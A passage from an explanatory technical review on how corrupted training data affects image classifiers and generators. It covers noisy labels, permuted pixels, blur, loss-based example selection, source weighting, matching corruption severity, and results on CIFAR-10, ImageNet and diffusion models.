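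In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after corrupting a quarter or half of the examples. They either replaced the label with a random one, rearranged the pixels by one fixed permutation, or replaced the picture with noise of the same average brightness and contrast. The table gives the lowest test error each network reached during training, averaged over five runs. Without corruption, this error was 4.3%.

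| | Ordinary training, 25% corrupted | Ordinary training, 50% corrupted | High-loss examples first, 25% corrupted | High-loss examples first, 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 8.5% | 13.3% | 12.3% | 33.7% |
| Pixels permuted | 5.0% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Replaced by noise | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 17.9% |

The study was done for the results in the last two columns. Selective Backprop, a method for speeding up training, mostly uses examples with high loss, on the theory that the network has already learned the rest. In the version shown, the chance of using an example is the square of the fraction of examples with lower loss. An example with a higher loss than 90% of the others has an 81% chance of being used, and one with the median loss has a 25% chance. On clean data, the method came within 20% of ordinary training's lowest error after processing a third as many examples.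 Selective Backprop's lowest error was 4.4%.

The method favoured examples with high loss, which in corrupted data are often the corrupted ones, so it trained on them more than ordinary training did. Hu and colleagues then tried choosing the examples the network was most uncertain about, regardless of the recorded label. A clear picture of a frog labelled "truck" has a high loss, but the network may be sure that it shows a frog, so the new rule skips it. The new rule greatly improved training with random labels, but it did slightly worse than the original rule when noise replaced the pictures, probably because the network is uncertain about pictures of pure noise.

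### Why reversible corruption can do more harm

Training on corrupted and clean examples together works only if the same rule fits both. If nobody restores the corrupted examples, it makes no difference whether they could be restored.

The two-feature predictor used earlier to explain merged columns shows this exactly. The first feature is informative, the second is pure noise, and a model trained on clean data has an error of 15.9%. Corrupt half of the data in one of two ways:

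| Corruption of half the data | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second feature | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two features exchanged | 1/3 | 1/3 | 24.0% |
| First feature replaced by noise | 1/3 | 0 | 15.9% |

Replacing the first feature with noise in half of the data makes those examples useless for training, but it doesn't change the final error. The weight on the informative feature falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but since the other weight is zero, every prediction stays the same. Exchanging the features loses no information, but it trains the model to rely on a feature that is useless in clean data. The calculation assumes unlimited data. With a small training set, losing half of the useful examples would also raise the error.

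In experiments by Capstick and colleagues, replacing a picture with noise did less harm than adding noise to it, even though replacement removes more information. This was true on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, the three datasets on which they compared the two. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60.1% with replaced pictures and 56.8% with added noise. These results fit the explanation that a network can learn to treat pure noise as a separate kind of input, unrelated to real pictures. A noisy photograph is similar enough to a clean one that what the network learns from it affects how it treats clean photographs.

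Konstantinov and Lampert also tested a method that trains a separate linear model on each source and combines the models by their geometric median, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to all of them. With 20 corrupted sources, weighting the sources clearly beat this median on 72 tasks for permuted features, 19 for label bias and at most 7 for each of the other four corruptions. A source with shuffled labels gives a model with no consistent direction. Sources with permuted features all share one permutation, so they give strong models that are wrong in the same way and together pull the median away from the clean models.

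For swapped colour channels, the median gave a result of only 7 tasks, compared with 60 for pooled training. Models trained on images with swapped channels are therefore probably much closer to the clean models than models trained on permuted features are. Both corruptions are reversible, but they may do harm for different reasons.

The fixed network may be the reason the channel swap does harm. ResNet-50 learned from photographs with normal colours, and in the 2019 experiments it could not adjust to blue foxes and orange skies. A network trained on the swapped pictures might handle both colour orders with little loss of accuracy, but none of the experiments described here tested this. The fixed network can't explain the harm from permuted features, because the features were permuted after the network had produced them. In that case the limitation is the linear classifier, which has only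 one weight for each column.

Hu and colleagues tested a more flexible learner. With half of the pictures corrupted, the error was 6.9% for a fixed pixel permutation and 6.7% for pure noise, so the permutation did about as much harm as noise even though it is reversible. Their network could presumably recognise a scrambled picture and process it separately, which a linear classifier cannot do. Random labels did the most harm, and the network could not treat mislabelled pictures separately because they look like any others.

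Another possible explanation is that colour matters for most of the tasks. When 30 sources had swapped channels, weighting clearly beat pooling on 78 tasks, although only about eight of the 85 attributes are colours. Colour can help with the other tasks because every photograph takes its labels from its kind of animal, so anything that helps to identify the animal helps with all 85 tasks. For example, blue water is a good clue that an animal lives in the sea.

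It is also possible that the reversible corruptions shift or stretch the features more. Konstantinov and Lampert also tested standardising each source before merging, which would remove such differences. If these differences were the problem, weighting should have had a smaller advantage over standardised data than over plain pooling. With 20 corrupted sources, its advantage over standardised data was about the same for swapped channels (57 tasks, compared with 60 over plain pooling) and slightly larger for permuted features (66 compared with 60).

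Blur did much more harm when the features were standardised, and the number of clear wins for weighting rose from 2 to 44. One possible reason is that the network's features vary less for blurred photographs than for sharp ones. In plain pooling, features close to the average have little effect on a linear model. Standardising would stretch them until they had as much influence as the features of sharp photographs. If this is right, blur did little harm in the 2019 experiments partly because the blurred sources had little influence on the pooled model.

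### Matching severity

The blur may also have been weak. Its standard deviation was 6 pixels, which blurs a large picture less than a small one, and Konstantinov and Lampert don't give the size of the pictures they blurred. If the pictures were already 224 pixels wide, stripes repeating every 10 pixels would keep less than a thousandth of their contrast. If they blurred photographs 1,000 pixels wide and then shrank them to 224, the standard deviation would shrink to about 1.3 pixels, and stripes repeating every 10 pixels in the final picture would keep 70% of their contrast.

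Shrinking an image can also weaken dead pixels, because it usually averages neighbouring pixels, which turns black and white specks into a faint grain. Shrinking does not weaken a channel swap. Unmatched severity could therefore explain much of the difference between swapped channels and the two lossy corruptions.

The two label corruptions were not equally severe, even though both were applied to every example. If the tasks' base rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, label bias would make half of the labels wrong on average, and shuffling would make a third wrong.

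There is no agreed way to make different corruptions equally strong. For their study of CIFAR-10, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues took the levels for blur and dead pixels from earlier papers and chose levels of Gaussian noise that looked about as bad to them. But damage that looks equally bad to a person may not harm a network equally. In their results, blur reduced accuracy on clean pictures more than dead pixels did, which is the opposite order from the 2019 experiments. The benchmark of Islam and colleagues has separate settings for the kind of damage and its severity, so researchers can study one kind at several strengths, but two kinds at the same level aren't necessarily equally strong.

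Severity is easier to measure by counting how many values were altered. *QuAIL* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable tables, reports corruption in 40% of cells in the worst columns, 5% in the mildest and about 10% overall. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026), which covers image generators, corrupts 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures in one experiment and 20% or 40% of the labels in others. Two experiments with equal shares can still differ in how badly each value or picture is damaged.

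Matching by lost information seems more principled, but it doesn't match the harm. Take the source with one pixel per photograph, where the pixel originally carries 0.38 bits of information about the label and the best rule has an error of 16%. Three corruptions that leave it with about the same information have very different results:

| Corruption of the whole source | Information left | Error on clean data after training |
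|---|---|---|
| Half of the labels set to "black" | 0.10 bits | 60% |
| Half of the labels shuffled | 0.09 bits | 16% |
| Pixel dead with probability one half | 0.09 bits | 16% |

Label bias leaves slightly more information than the other two, but it makes "always black" the best rule for the corrupted data.

A third option is to adjust the strength of each corruption until models trained and tested on the corrupted sources all reach the same accuracy. This would work well for blur and dead pixels. It fails for permuted features, because a linear model does as well on a permuted source as on a clean one. Permutation would therefore count as harmless, although it ruined the merged data in 2019.

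A single ranking of the six corruptions would depend on the scale. A more informative experiment would vary the strength of each corruption and the number of affected sources, and report the error on clean data after pooled training for every combination. The 2019 study varied the number of sources and the share of altered examples, but used only one strength of blur and one density of dead pixels. It also summarised most tasks by counts instead of error rates.

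### Larger datasets and networks

Animals with Attributes 2 and CIFAR-10 are small datasets by current standards, and a linear classifier is one of the simplest models. However, a better network doesn't necessarily lose less accuracy when data is corrupted. Capstick and colleagues also trained a stronger network on CIFAR-10, using the existing technique for noisy data mentioned above. It reached 87.7% accuracy on clean data, almost 20 points more than their small network. With four of ten sources corrupted, random labels still lowered its accuracy by 11.6 points, and shuffled pieces, again the mildest corruption, lowered it by 4.7.

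They found a similar drop in accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. They divided the pictures into 100 sources, gave the pictures in 40 of those sources random labels, and trained a ResNet-50, this time updating all its layers. The share of test pictures whose correct class was among the network's five best guesses fell from 61.3% to 46.3%. Loss Adapted Plasticity raised it to 54.5%.

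Their largest experiment used more than a million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Three of the ten sources had random labels and two had noisy pictures, so the results don't separate the two kinds of damage. They do show how much the measured harm depends on when training stops:

| | Best accuracy during training | Average over the last 10 of 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.1% | 43.0% |
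| Loss Adapted Plasticity | 70.6% | 66.3% |

These figures also count a picture as correct if its class is among the five best guesses. Ordinary training was only 2.6 points behind at its peak accuracy, but 23 points behind by the end because it had memorised so many wrong labels. Most of the results from Capstick and colleagues, like those of Hu and colleagues, use the best accuracy during training, so they show the harm when training stops at the right time. In the ImageNet experiment, a validation set with the same faults as the training set was enough to find that time.

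Corruption can even help some large models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 image generators on ImageNet and on CC3M, a set of captioned web pictures. The generators were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a class label or a caption. In the main experiments, they replaced up to 20% of the ImageNet labels with random ones and swapped up to 20% of the CC3M captions between pictures, which is a form of label shuffling.

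Generators trained with up to 7.5% corruption made more realistic and varied pictures than those trained on clean data. With more corruption, almost all the measures got worse, although some stayed better than with clean data. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified mathematical model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. A generator trained with perfect labels can stay too close to its training examples, and a little label noise spreads its output over more of the cloud.

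This doesn't contradict the results for classifiers, because a classifier has to give the right label, while a generator's scores depend largely on how realistic and varied its pictures are. Chen and colleagues corrupted only labels and captions, so their results don't show whether a few blurred or speckled pictures would also help. A generator might learn to reproduce the blur and speckles.
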